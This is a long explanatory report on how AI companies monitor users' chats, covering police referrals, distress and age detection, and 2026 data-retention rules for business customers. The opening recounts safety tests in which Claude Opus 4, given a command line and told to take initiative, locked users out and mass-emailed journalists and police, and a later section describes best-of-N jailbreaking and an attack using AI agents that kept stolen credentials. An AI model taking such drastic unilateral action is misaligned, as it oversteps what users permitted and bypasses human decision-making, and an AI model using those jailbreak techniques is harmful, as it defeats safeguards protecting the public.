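The earliest outcry was about a model's behavior in tests. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a system card, a document about the model's abilities and risks. The card described tests in which users were doing something seriously wrong, and the model had access to a command line and had been told something like "take initiative". The model frequently took drastic action, such as locking users out of systems or sending mass emails to journalists and law enforcement. Older models had done the same, but less readily, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic faces backlash to Claude 4 Opus behavior that contacts authorities*.

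An ordinary chat with Claude involved neither the command line nor the instruction, so the test was poor evidence of what would happen to a normal user. The longer-term worry remained. O'Reilly's *Whistle-Blowing Models*, a commentary on the tests, argued that nobody can make people forget that an AI can inform the police, and that lawmakers and the police will almost certainly make demands. It also pointed out that planning a murder differs from writing a murder mystery, and that neither an AI nor a person can reliably guess which one a user has in mind.

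In August 2025, OpenAI mentioned in the middle of a long post about users in mental distress that it was sending the conversations of people planning to harm others to a small team of reviewers. If the reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", OpenAI might refer the case to the police. It would not refer people at risk of harming themselves.

Al-Sibai, in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*, reported that many readers thought armed police would make a mental health crisis worse. Earlier that year, police had killed a man who had developed psychosis while using a chatbot. Al-Sibai asked how OpenAI would locate users and deal with "swatters", who could pose as someone else and type threats so that police would raid that person's home. Stephen Hardwick, a public defender, worried about criminal defence lawyers,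 who often write about crimes. The AI developer Charles McGuinness recalled Edward Snowden's revelations about technology companies' cooperation with US surveillance. Others expected OpenAI to report more kinds of conversation under pressure from governments and the public.

Ari Cohn, a lawyer at the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, was less sympathetic to the critics. He thought the policy was an entirely predictable result of suing OpenAI and campaigning against it whenever an unwell user came to harm. He had a point, and events the next year strengthened his argument.

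Most of the complaints were social media posts. They resemble the objections to Gmail in 2004, especially the fear of how scanning might later be used, but the Gmail critics also organised a joint letter and gained the support of a state senator. OpenAI kept its policy and received little more than some bad publicity, so the episode barely counts as backlash.

### The promised privilege and encryption

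Critics accused OpenAI of contradicting its chief executive, Sam Altman, who had publicly called for chats with AI to be as private as a conversation with a therapist, lawyer or doctor. Altman (2025) replied to some of this criticism on 16 September in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*. He wrote that OpenAI was asking policymakers to protect conversations with AI as the law protects what people tell a doctor or lawyer. He also promised security features that would keep chats private even from OpenAI's employees. Software would still look for serious misuse, though, and people might review the worst cases, such as threats to someone's life.

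In the same post, Altman announced that if a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact the parents and, if it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent, the authorities. The August post had ruled out referrals for self-harm only weeks earlier, so the critics who predicted that reporting would expand were right, at least about teenagers.

A legal privilege would not have met the main objection of August. It would have stopped courts and the police from forcing OpenAI to reveal a user's chats, including to opponents in a lawsuit, but Altman's exceptions would still have let OpenAI go to the police itself. Many American states similarly require or allow therapists to warn a person whom a patient threatens. But a therapist knows the patient, often from months of conversations, while OpenAI's reviewers read the words of a stranger whom software picked out.

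The encryption plan came two months later, when The New York Times was suing OpenAI and had demanded 20 million ChatGPT conversations. In *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025), OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, attacked the demand and promised "client-side encryption for your messages with ChatGPT", which would make them inaccessible even to OpenAI. Fully automated systems would look for safety problems, and only serious misuse and critical risks might go to a small, highly vetted team.

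Stuckey did not explain how this would work, and it is harder than encrypting a messaging app because the model has to read a message to answer it. One possible design would run the model inside sealed hardware that decrypts a message, answers it and keeps nothing its operator can read. The safety classifier would have to run there too, and the hardware would release a conversation to reviewers only if the classifier flagged it. Users would depend on that classifier much as iPhone owners would have depended on Apple's matching system. The base-rate problem would be worse, because Apple wanted to match known pictures and planned to wait for 30 matches before anyone looked.

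The design would also make the reviewers' work harder, because they are supposed to read a flagged message in light of the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. If the hardware released only the flagged message, they would be judging without context, as Google's reviewers did. Releasing the whole history would give them that context, but a single false alarm would then expose everything the user had ever typed.

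A year later there was little sign that either promise had been kept. OpenAI's April 2026 description of its monitoring did not mention encryption, and said that reviewers read flagged conversations in context. The public policy agenda that OpenAI (2026) published that June had headings on subjects such as youth safety, deepfakes and energy, but none on privacy or a privilege for conversations. OpenAI may still be working on both, but in the meantime users have the exceptions Altman listed without the protections.

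### Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026, a ChatGPT user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's systems had flagged the attacker's chats for human review months earlier, and employees knew about them, according to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026). An internal safety team reportedly urged OpenAI to call the authorities, but OpenAI closed the account instead, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's new privacy policy* (2026).

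This became public only after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Supporters of police referrals could then cite a real attacker, whereas people who objected in August 2025 had argued about a hypothetical innocent user.

OpenAI has since said that it would report such an account today, according to Machine Brief's *OpenAI Would Now Alert Police About the Canadian Shooter*. Its published test has changed in that direction. In August 2025 it said it "may" refer cases involving an imminent threat of serious physical harm. In April 2026 it wrote that it does notify the police when a conversation shows an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, and that a risk can qualify even if the user doesn't mention the target, the means or the timing of an attack. This makes "imminent" hard to interpret. Reviewers who don't know when an attack might happen can hardly tell whether it will happen soon, so in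 practice the test now seems to depend on how worried they are.

A ban alone takes ChatGPT away from the user without alerting anyone who could help or stop them, which is a serious weakness.

Lawsuits soon followed, and Futurism, a technology news site, reported a "barrage" of them over OpenAI's failure to report the attacker. According to the LessWrong post, families sued for negligence, a similar suit followed over a shooting at Florida State University, and plaintiffs in more than twenty cases now accuse OpenAI of failing to act on users who were moving toward violence or suicide. AI Law Wiki's *OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures* (2026) cites anonymous sources who said that in May 2026 some OpenAI employees were raising alarms about threats the company had not reported to the police.

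These families are in a different position from the two women who sued Apple over iCloud, because Apple had never identified the images in their case. OpenAI had identified the account, and its staff had discussed whether to call the police. If courts treat this knowledge as a reason to hold OpenAI responsible, monitoring users will expose a company to a legal risk that it could avoid by not monitoring. That would give companies a reason either to report users readily or not to monitor at all, though after Tumbler Ridge a large AI company could hardly stop monitoring.

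With hindsight, OpenAI should have reported the account. But the same decision would have applied to everyone with similar chats, and OpenAI has not said how many there were. Suppose that reviewers see 1,000 such accounts in a year and that one belongs to a future attacker. A rule that catches the attacker also sends the police to 999 other people. If there are only ten such accounts, hardly anyone would object to reporting them all. Machine Brief warned that most reports under a broad rule would concern fiction writers and other harmless people, but gave no data.

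The best argument for reporting is that the police can find out things a chatbot company doesn't know, such as whether a person owns guns or has threatened someone before. A report that looks weak to OpenAI may look serious to them, and they can drop it if it doesn't. The best argument against reporting, which readers made in August 2025, is that a visit from armed officers is itself dangerous for someone in a crisis. Which argument is stronger depends mostly on the police force that receives the report, and that varies because OpenAI has users all over the world.

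The company also faces more pressure to report than not to. If it fails to report an attacker, the families of identifiable victims can sue, whereas a harmless person it reports may be frightened, embarrassed or arrested but is unlikely to want publicity. A company in this position is therefore likely to report more, whether or not it should.

### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI told the police or other authorities about users more than 200 times between July and September 2026. When it published the figure on 30 October, it said the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". It did not give the countries or agencies involved, the kinds of threat, the number of arrests or the total for any earlier quarter (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). It also gave no count of chats ended or accounts banned (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI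 Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*).

OpenAI had 800 million weekly users in November 2025, so 200 referrals come to about one for every four million users. With so few referrals, much depends on the reviewers. If the software wrongly flagged only one user in 10,000 during the quarter, reviewers would have to look at the chats of 80,000 innocent people. To arrive at some 200 referrals, they would have to pick out about one case in 400.

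Governments also ask OpenAI for data about users. The counts below come from OpenAI's report for the second half of 2025 and its *Trust & transparency* page for the first half of 2026.

| Government requests to OpenAI | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| For account data without content | 224 | 620 |
| For the content of chats | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency requests | 10 | 28 |

In the first half of 2026, governments asked OpenAI for the content of chats about 73 times a quarter. In the next quarter, OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to the authorities on its own initiative. Even if requests for content had doubled that quarter, after nearly doubling before, referrals would still have outnumbered them. The two numbers may be linked, since police who receive a referral will often want the rest of the conversation.

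OpenAI's rules for answering government requests are stricter than its test for referring users to the police. Under the policy in effect since January (OpenAI, 2026), it hands over user data only in response to a valid legal process, or if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury. In late 2025, it released data in one of ten emergency cases. It may have refused the others or had no data to give. The legal process protects users against the police, but it doesn't apply when a company goes to the police unasked.

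Anthropic publishes much more about bans and nothing about referrals for violence. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives these figures for January to June 2026:

| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 398,000 |
| Appeals that succeeded | 42,000 |
| Reports to NCMEC | 15,079 |
| of which hash matches | 12,614 |
| of which new material found by a classifier | 2,018 |
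| of which grooming, trafficking and similar | 193 |

Anthropic bans about 63,000 accounts a day, but that number is a poor measure of dangerous conversations. The company bans people for breaking any of its terms, including the rule about which countries may use Claude, and it blocks fraudulent accounts. That may be why only 3.5% of banned users appealed. More than one in ten of those who appealed got their accounts back. At Meta, only 2.3% of appeals over suspected CSAM and grooming succeeded in 2024, though the two companies were judging very different things.

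The reports to NCMEC are easier to interpret. Hash matching produced 84% of them. Most of what people type to a chatbot is new, but users also upload pictures, and some of those are copies of known ones. The three categories add up to 14,825, leaving 254 reports unaccounted for. OpenAI made 126,597 reports to NCMEC in the same six months, more than eight times as many.

An outsider could in principle check the CSAM figures, because a trained person can look at a picture and say whether the software was right. Nobody can check a prediction of violence this way, because if the police visit someone and no attack follows, the visit may have prevented it or there may never have been a plan. OpenAI could still publish how many referrals led to charges, how many the police dismissed, and how many flags its reviewers rejected. It has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the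 second half of 2026, with updates every six months, but it has not committed to including any of these numbers.

### New complaints in 2026

Privacy criticism of the companies continued after Tumbler Ridge. Lawsuits in September 2026 concerned Project Lily, in which contractors read people's chats to evaluate models. The safety argument for reading flagged conversations doesn't apply to this work, because the contractors weren't looking for misuse. Someone can accept that a reviewer may read a death threat without agreeing that a contractor may read about their divorce to judge the chatbot's answer.

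Anthropic changed its privacy policy for consumer accounts on 8 July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026). The LessWrong post *Anthropic's new privacy policy* was mainly an objection to a clause that lets the company share personal data with the authorities or others when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary. The clause covers four purposes:

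- obeying the law
- preventing serious harm to people or property
- dealing with fraud or other illegal activity
- enforcing Anthropic's terms and protecting the rights and safety of Anthropic, its users or others

The post's writer suspected that Anthropic wanted protection against lawsuits like those OpenAI faced. Anthropic would judge its own good faith, and "illegal activity" could come to include protesting or being gay if a government made those things crimes. The writer also noticed that Anthropic's guidance on government requests is narrower, since the company promises to insist on a warrant or subpoena unless harm is imminent, but expected the broader text to apply if the two conflicted.

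The forum's filter rejected the post under its rule against AI-written text, so the post is not evidence of public opinion. The clause was also less new than the writer implied. ConductAtlas, which analyses companies' terms, had read the earlier policy as already letting Anthropic disclose conversations on its own judgement, for safety, to prevent fraud or to enforce its contractual rights. But the writer's point about the wording is fair. Microsoft relied on a similar clause when it searched a blogger's Hotmail account. Anthropic's clause allows more than the company says it does, and users have to trust the company not to go further.

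### Three arrests

On 26 September 2026 a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, allegedly told Claude that she intended to "shoot up" the sheriff's office. Early the next morning she allegedly wrote about getting a new gun and a "last chance". Anthropic's software flagged the messages and, because they were so serious, passed them to human reviewers, who reported them to the police. Deputies detained her at her home without incident. This account comes from the arrest report, as described in Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026). Anthropic has not confirmed it, and prosecutors have yet to prove what she wrote and meant.

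The sheriff, Carmine Marceno, said she had told officers that she used AI like a "diary". Wilkins thought she didn't know that employees could read her chats, and suggested that Anthropic was trying to avoid another Tumbler Ridge. On the facts in the report, the referral is hard to fault, because the messages named a target and mentioned a weapon. A company that ignored them would have had no defence if she had meant them.

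The criminal charge is more debatable than the referral. She is charged with making a written threat, a second-degree felony. Florida's law on written threats applies to messages sent in a way that lets another person view them, so a private paper diary would not normally count. A chat with Claude may count because Anthropic's reviewers can read it. If the courts accept this, the possibility of human review might be part of what made her messages a crime, as well as how they were discovered. Her lawyers could argue that she was not threatening anyone if she thought only a machine would see her words.

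OpenAI linked to news stories about two of its referrals. One was a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other involved a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. Police accused him of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held the farmer for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is innocent.

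If those dates are right, police arrested the farmer around 20 June. OpenAI must have reported him before then, so the case it cited to support its third-quarter figure was probably not one of the "over 200".

His lawyer also complained that OpenAI had given investigators only what the farmer typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, the omission is serious, because the replies could show whether he was asking for help with a plan, playing out a story or answering leading questions. OpenAI's reviewers are supposed to judge flagged messages in context, and the people deciding whether to keep someone in custody need that context at least as much.

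Police also arrested a former Goldman Sachs analyst in 2026 after OpenAI referred messages the analyst had sent to ChatGPT. Like the other two cases, this one became known because it ended in an arrest. If police visited someone who had only been writing a thriller and left without arresting them, there would probably be no news story or court record, and OpenAI has not published a count of such visits.

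## Detecting distress and age from what people write, 2014 to 2026

ChatGPT's software looks for users who may be dangerous, and also for users who may be suicidal, delusional or under 18. OpenAI hopes to help this second group, so a correct flag should in principle do them no harm. But the flag is a guess about someone's health or age, and it is hard to check. A reviewer who reads that someone "can't go on like this" may not be able to tell whether the writer means their life or their job.

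Detection errors affect people who have done nothing wrong. A father could receive an alert that his daughter has been discussing suicide when she was writing a short story. An adult mistaken for a minor can be limited to a restricted version of the service until they prove their age.

### Samaritans Radar

On 29 October 2014 Samaritans, a British suicide-prevention charity, released a free tool for Twitter called Radar. People who signed up got an email whenever someone they followed posted a phrase on a list, such as "help me" or "hate myself". The email linked to the tweet and to advice on offering support. Samaritans (2014) presented this as a second chance to notice a worrying tweet from a friend. A 2013 study that linked the rate of such tweets to suicide rates had encouraged the charity, but a link between rates is weak evidence of whether the writer of any one tweet is in danger.

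Samaritans Radar showed people only tweets they could already see, but many Twitter users were furious. The strongest objections came from people with mental health problems who used Twitter for support. The tool didn't tell them that someone was monitoring them or ask whether they minded. They expected people to censor themselves, and pointed out that a bully could sign up as easily as a friend and get an email whenever the victim was most vulnerable. A petition asking Twitter to suspend the app drew more than 1,200 signatures, according to The Independent's *Samaritans suspends app amidst fears it could be used to troll*.

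Samaritans argued that data protection law probably allowed Radar because people's lives were at stake, but objections continued. The charity suspended the tool after nine days, apologised a week later, and closed it permanently in March 2015, deleting all its data. Radar had required consent only from the follower who received the alerts, when it should have come from the person in distress.

### Facebook's suicide detection

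Facebook began testing similar software in 2017 and extended it to most of the world that November. It looked for posts and live videos by people who might be suicidal, partly by detecting friends' comments such as "Are you OK?" Trained reviewers then decided whether to show the person a helpline, suggest a friend to talk to, or ask the emergency services to visit. A year later Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people.

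Users could not opt out. Facebook did not offer the system in the EU, where data protection law usually requires explicit consent to use health information. Elsewhere, researchers and journalists criticized it, mainly because Facebook revealed so little about its accuracy. The opposition was much weaker than it had been to Radar, and Facebook kept the system. Its alerts went to the company's staff and sometimes to the police, so a bully could not use them, and most users probably never knew it existed. Facebook published no figures on how many of the 3,500 had needed a visit or how the visits went.

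### Crisis Text Line's data

Crisis Text Line is an American non-profit whose volunteers answer text messages from people in distress. In January 2022 Politico reported that the non-profit had given anonymised conversations to Loris.ai, a company it partly owned. Loris used them to develop software that helps customer service agents understand how customers feel, according to the BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship*.

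Crisis Text Line replied that it had removed all identifying details and kept control of the data. EPIC, an American privacy group, said that using crisis messages for commercial research was unethical however carefully they had been anonymized. Within days the helpline ended the arrangement and told its users in *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* that it had heard their concerns. Founding board member danah boyd wrote in *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* that the board had been wrong to share the data, though the sharing had stopped earlier, when the helpline changed its leadership. Trujillo (2025), defending the helpline, wrote that it had made Loris return or delete the data and had made no money from it.

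EPIC's objection applied even if no one could be identified. People had texted the helpline to get help, and they did not expect their messages to be used to improve a company's complaints department. This was mild function creep, since the new purpose was harmless in itself. But even mild function creep can harm a helpline, because people in crisis will only text a service they trust.

### How many ChatGPT users seem to be in distress

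Many people use ChatGPT like a helpline. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimated the share of users who showed signs of three problems. The last column of the table applies those shares to the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
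|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap, so they can't be added together. The figure for messages about suicide includes both explicit and implicit signs, while the figure for users counts only explicit ones.

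OpenAI called these its best current estimates and warned that small differences in measurement could change them a lot. The base-rate problem applies here too. If the software wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, which would be very good for a classifier that reads text, those errors alone would come to 0.05% of all users, and about 70% of the people in the first row would have no sign of psychosis or mania. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases, and compared this to testing for a rare disease. It did not publish the detector's error rate.

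The test results OpenAI did publish measure ChatGPT's answers. For each problem, the company collected more than 1,000 difficult conversations, chosen because earlier models tended to handle them badly, and used software to grade the replies against its own guidelines.

| Conversations about | Previous GPT-5 | Updated GPT-5 | Clinicians: fewer bad answers than GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% | 92% | 39% |
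| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% |

Psychiatrists and psychologists produced the last column by rating more than 1,800 answers. They agreed on whether an answer was good 71% to 77% of the time. This is moderate agreement, as chance alone would produce 50%. OpenAI gave no figure for how often clinicians would agree that a given user was in distress, which is the judgement an alert would depend on.

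ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) misinterpreted the 91% score as meaning that ChatGPT fails to direct people to professional help 9% of the time. OpenAI had chosen the test conversations because they were difficult, and said that the error rates did not represent ordinary use.

### Routing, parents and trusted contacts

OpenAI's mildest response to a flag is to change which model answers. In September 2025 it began sending some conversations that showed acute distress to its slower reasoning models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). Some paying users complained that ChatGPT had switched models without telling them. If the flag is wrong, the user gets replies in a different tone, and no other person learns of it.

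ChatGPT also summarises warning signs from earlier conversations so that it can recognise risks that build slowly. In May 2026 OpenAI limited these summaries to self-harm and harm to others, but said it might later explore similar methods for biology and cyber safety. If it does, a system first used to find people who need help would also be used to find suspects.

Alerting other people is a bigger step. Since autumn 2025, OpenAI may message parents who have linked their account to their teenager's if its software and a human reviewer find signs of acute distress. The parents can't read the conversations. In July 2026 the company also began alerting parents when it closes a linked teenager's account over violent threats or acts, according to OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026). In August it added alerts about eating disorders, as part of a new version of the service described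 in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

Apple dropped its alerts to parents over nude pictures after critics warned that they could expose children to hostile families. Alerts about distress could do the same, since some teenagers are in distress because of their parents. In *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), OpenAI promised to share only what parents or emergency responders need to protect the teenager. But even from a message with no details, a violent parent would learn that the child has been talking.

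In 2026, news coverage carried the criticism that the alerts hardly ever came. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the children's media charity Common Sense Media, tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the August launch. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or eating disorders on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert arrived. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe*, described a tester who posed as a 13-year-old and talked about harming herself for 15 minutes without triggering an alert. Others went on for half an hour and for an hour, also without an alert. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported that alerts came only on accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. OpenAI disputed the findings, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two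 Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). The institute takes money from the industry, including makers of some products it tests, but keeps editorial control.

If the institute is right that alerts depend on an account's history, the design resembles Apple's threshold of 30 matches. Waiting for a pattern prevents many false alarms, but it also misses a child whose first conversation is the serious one. Every tester played a teenager in trouble, so the test could find missed alerts but not false alarms. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how often an alert frightens a family for no reason, so it is hard to say whether the company should lower its threshold.

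For adults, OpenAI introduced an optional feature in May 2026, which OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes step by step:

1. The user names one adult in the settings, who has a week to accept.
2. If the software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start the conversation themselves.
3. A small team of trained reviewers looks at the case, aiming to do so within an hour.
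4. If they agree that the risk is serious, the contact gets a short message saying that self-harm came up and encouraging them to check in. It includes nothing the user wrote.

Either person can end the arrangement at any time. The arrangement avoids Radar's main mistake, because the person in distress chooses who will be told and is warned first.

Few people may know about the feature, however. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) found that its reporter, her editor and several other users had never been told about it. When a colleague asked about it on a new account, ChatGPT suggested she was thinking of a different app. The feature doesn't work in voice conversations. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but gave no numbers.

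### Guessing who is under 18

OpenAI can apply its rules for teenagers only if it knows which users are teenagers, and teenagers can lie about their birth dates. In January 2026, according to *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), OpenAI began rolling out software that estimates users' ages on its consumer plans. The software considers the topics people discuss, the times of day they use ChatGPT, how they use their account and how long they have had it. Its estimate can override the birth date a user gave. Altman had said in September 2025 that OpenAI would treat users as under 18 when unsure of their age.

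Adults whom the software moves to the teenage version get an email and can appeal by giving a live selfie or a government ID to Persona, an outside company. In Italy, Persona may ask for both. Until they verify their age, they lose romantic, sexual and violent role-play, among other things. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says Persona deletes the pictures within seven days and passes on only a birth date or an estimated age. It also says verification isn't open to every account. Altman conceded that asking for ID compromises adults' privacy but thought the trade-off worthwhile.

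Two measurements suggest that OpenAI's age-detection software misses many minors. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the software had classed minors as adults about 12% of the time. This worried staff because OpenAI was planning to let adults generate erotic content. The Youth AI Safety Institute registered test accounts as adults and used them over many days. The software never moved one to the teenage version, even after testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it.

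OpenAI has not published how often its software mistakes adults for minors, but TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* collected complaints from adults stuck in the teenage version. Among a billion users, a tenth of them under 18, software that missed 12% of the minors and wrongly flagged 2% of the adults would treat 12 million minors as adults and 18 million adults as minors. About one in six people in the teenage version would then be an adult. The 2% is invented, but almost any plausible rate would affect millions because there are so many more adults than minors.

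An adult can correct the mistake only by giving more personal information than the software had. Adults who don't want their age predicted at all must do the same, because OpenAI stops predicting a person's age only after Persona has verified it.

### Why OpenAI does not send the police

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) announced police referrals for threats to others, but said the company was "currently not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement" because people's conversations with ChatGPT are so private. OpenAI could also have argued that armed officers can make a mental health crisis worse, as critics were already saying about referrals for threats to others.

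For adults, the policy appears to hold. When OpenAI described its checks in April 2026, it mentioned the police only for risks to other people. For self-harm, ChatGPT points people to helplines and, in the most serious cases, urges them to seek emergency help. The trusted contact feature, announced nine days later, also left out the police. But OpenAI has not repeated its promise, which the word "currently" had already weakened. It made 200 or more referrals in the third quarter of 2026 but, as Bot Mutiny noted, gave no breakdown, so the figure doesn't show whether the policy still holds.

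There are two exceptions. OpenAI may contact the authorities if a teenager is in imminent danger and it can't reach the parents, and it may give data to police who ask for it in an emergency. Neither is a routine check on adults like the one Facebook set up in 2017.

### Families and critics

Bereaved families want more intervention. Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide at 29, had told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but not her parents, therapist or best friend, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 over his death at 16. In the lawsuit, quoted in 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*, they accuse ChatGPT of pulling him "deeper into a dark and hopeless place". They also allege that OpenAI's software had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm and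 that the company did nothing. Families made the same complaint after Tumbler Ridge. According to OpenAI, a California court has since coordinated a number of such cases into one proceeding.

Some mental health advocates object to intervention without consent because a stranger's phone call can lead to a police visit or forced treatment. Trans Lifeline, an American peer-support phone line, therefore refuses to send emergency services to callers who haven't agreed to it. The critics of Radar added that people who know someone is watching will stop saying how they feel.

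Rottenberg's case supports arguments both for and against alerts. An alert might have brought her parents to her in time. But she told ChatGPT things she would tell nobody else, and she might not have written them if she had expected it to alert her parents. No published study measures how many people alerts would save or how many they would deter from confiding in a chatbot.

The clinicians NPR interviewed mostly favoured letting people choose a contact in advance. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide-prevention charity, had held focus groups with people who live with suicidal thoughts. They wanted to name a contact while they were thinking clearly. Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins University thought OpenAI should offer the feature to everyone before an emergency. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide-prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, saw some value in it but doubted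 that a chatbot could persuade people to sign up if they had never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts. She said people who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others, so those at greatest risk may be the least willing to name someone.

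## Storing business customers' AI conversations for safety checks, 2026

AI companies keep what consumers type to a chatbot and can review it later. Banks, hospitals and law firms often can't accept that, so OpenAI and Anthropic offer approved business customers zero data retention (ZDR), meaning they don't keep prompts and responses after answering. Software still checks each request as it arrives. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew ZDR for its most capable models because it wanted to look for misuse that can be detected only across multiple requests. Businesses objected, and within three months OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced systems that would check for such misuse without their staff seeing the text.

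### Misuse that no single request shows

Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Either conversation could come from a student or a system administrator, but together they look like preparation for a break-in.

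Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, which is a weak argument for storing what people type. In this attack, someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets past the safeguards. If each variation has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is about 95% (1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>). But even under zero data retention, Anthropic kept the results of its safety classifiers, so it could already have noticed an account that set them off hundreds of times.

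Storing conversations matters more when no single step sets off an alarm. When someone uses a company's stolen login key, each request looks ordinary, and only a change in the account's behaviour reveals the theft. In September, Anthropic described an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent assigned attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). An agent can also go wrong without an attacker, for example by continuing after its user tells it to stop.

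Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, wrote that unusual activity is much easier to detect "over hours or days of behaviour", according to The Stack. This supports keeping data for a while, but not specifically for a month. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* noted that Anthropic did not argue for 30 days over any other period.

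Looking at many requests together does not remove false positives. Suppose that in a given month 1% of accounts ask about software weaknesses, 1% about remote access and 1% about what security tools detect. If the three were unrelated, only one account in a million would ask about all of them. But people who test their employer's defences for a living ask about all three every week. If one account in 500 belongs to such a tester, the pattern turns up about 2,000 times as often as it would by chance, and nearly everyone who fits it is innocent. Apple's one-in-a-trillion figure had the same weakness. Telling a tester from an attacker requires knowing who the person is.

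### The 30-day rule

Anthropic introduced the rule on 9 June 2026 with Claude Fable 5. Fable is the public version of Mythos 5, which only approved partners can use. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards in areas such as hacking and biology. Under the rule, Anthropic keeps everything that customers send to models of this class, and every answer, for 30 days. This applies wherever a customer buys the model, including through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A business with a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement could keep it for older models, but had to turn retention on wherever it wanted to use Fable.

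By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the stored conversations. If software flags one for potential harm, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log they cannot alter records each visit. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its software has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that Anthropic can keep flagged content, which reviewers can read, for up to two years.

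Anthropic said that it wanted the data for safety and had never trained models on business customers' data without explicit permission. Few of the complaints were about training.

### Microsoft and the regulated firms

Reuters, citing The Verge, reported on 10 June that Microsoft had restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 almost at once while its lawyers studied Anthropic's retention rule. Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* explained that if Anthropic's software flagged something an employee typed, investigators at Anthropic, a rival, might see customer data or company secrets. Microsoft was meanwhile offering the same model to its own customers, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft tells employees to avoid Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. GitHub (2026), which Microsoft owns, told buyers that Fable 5 required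 retention, unlike the other Claude models it sold. GitHub suspended the model on 12 June after an announcement by Anthropic, so those first days don't show what its customers thought of the rule.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on reasoning puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because it would have had to hand over its private questions. Many businesses also declined to use the model, according to the DeepLearning.AI article.

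Regulated firms had practical reasons to object. A bank that lets another company store its data may have to notify its customers, change contracts and satisfy its own rules on storage and auditing. Laws and professional rules also limit who may see privileged legal material, non-public financial information or reports on drug safety, and Anthropic's reviewers are not among those permitted. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets companies use outside processors under contract, so Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, overstated the problem in writing that storing such data violates the regulation. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* more accurately called the arrangement awkward to sign off.

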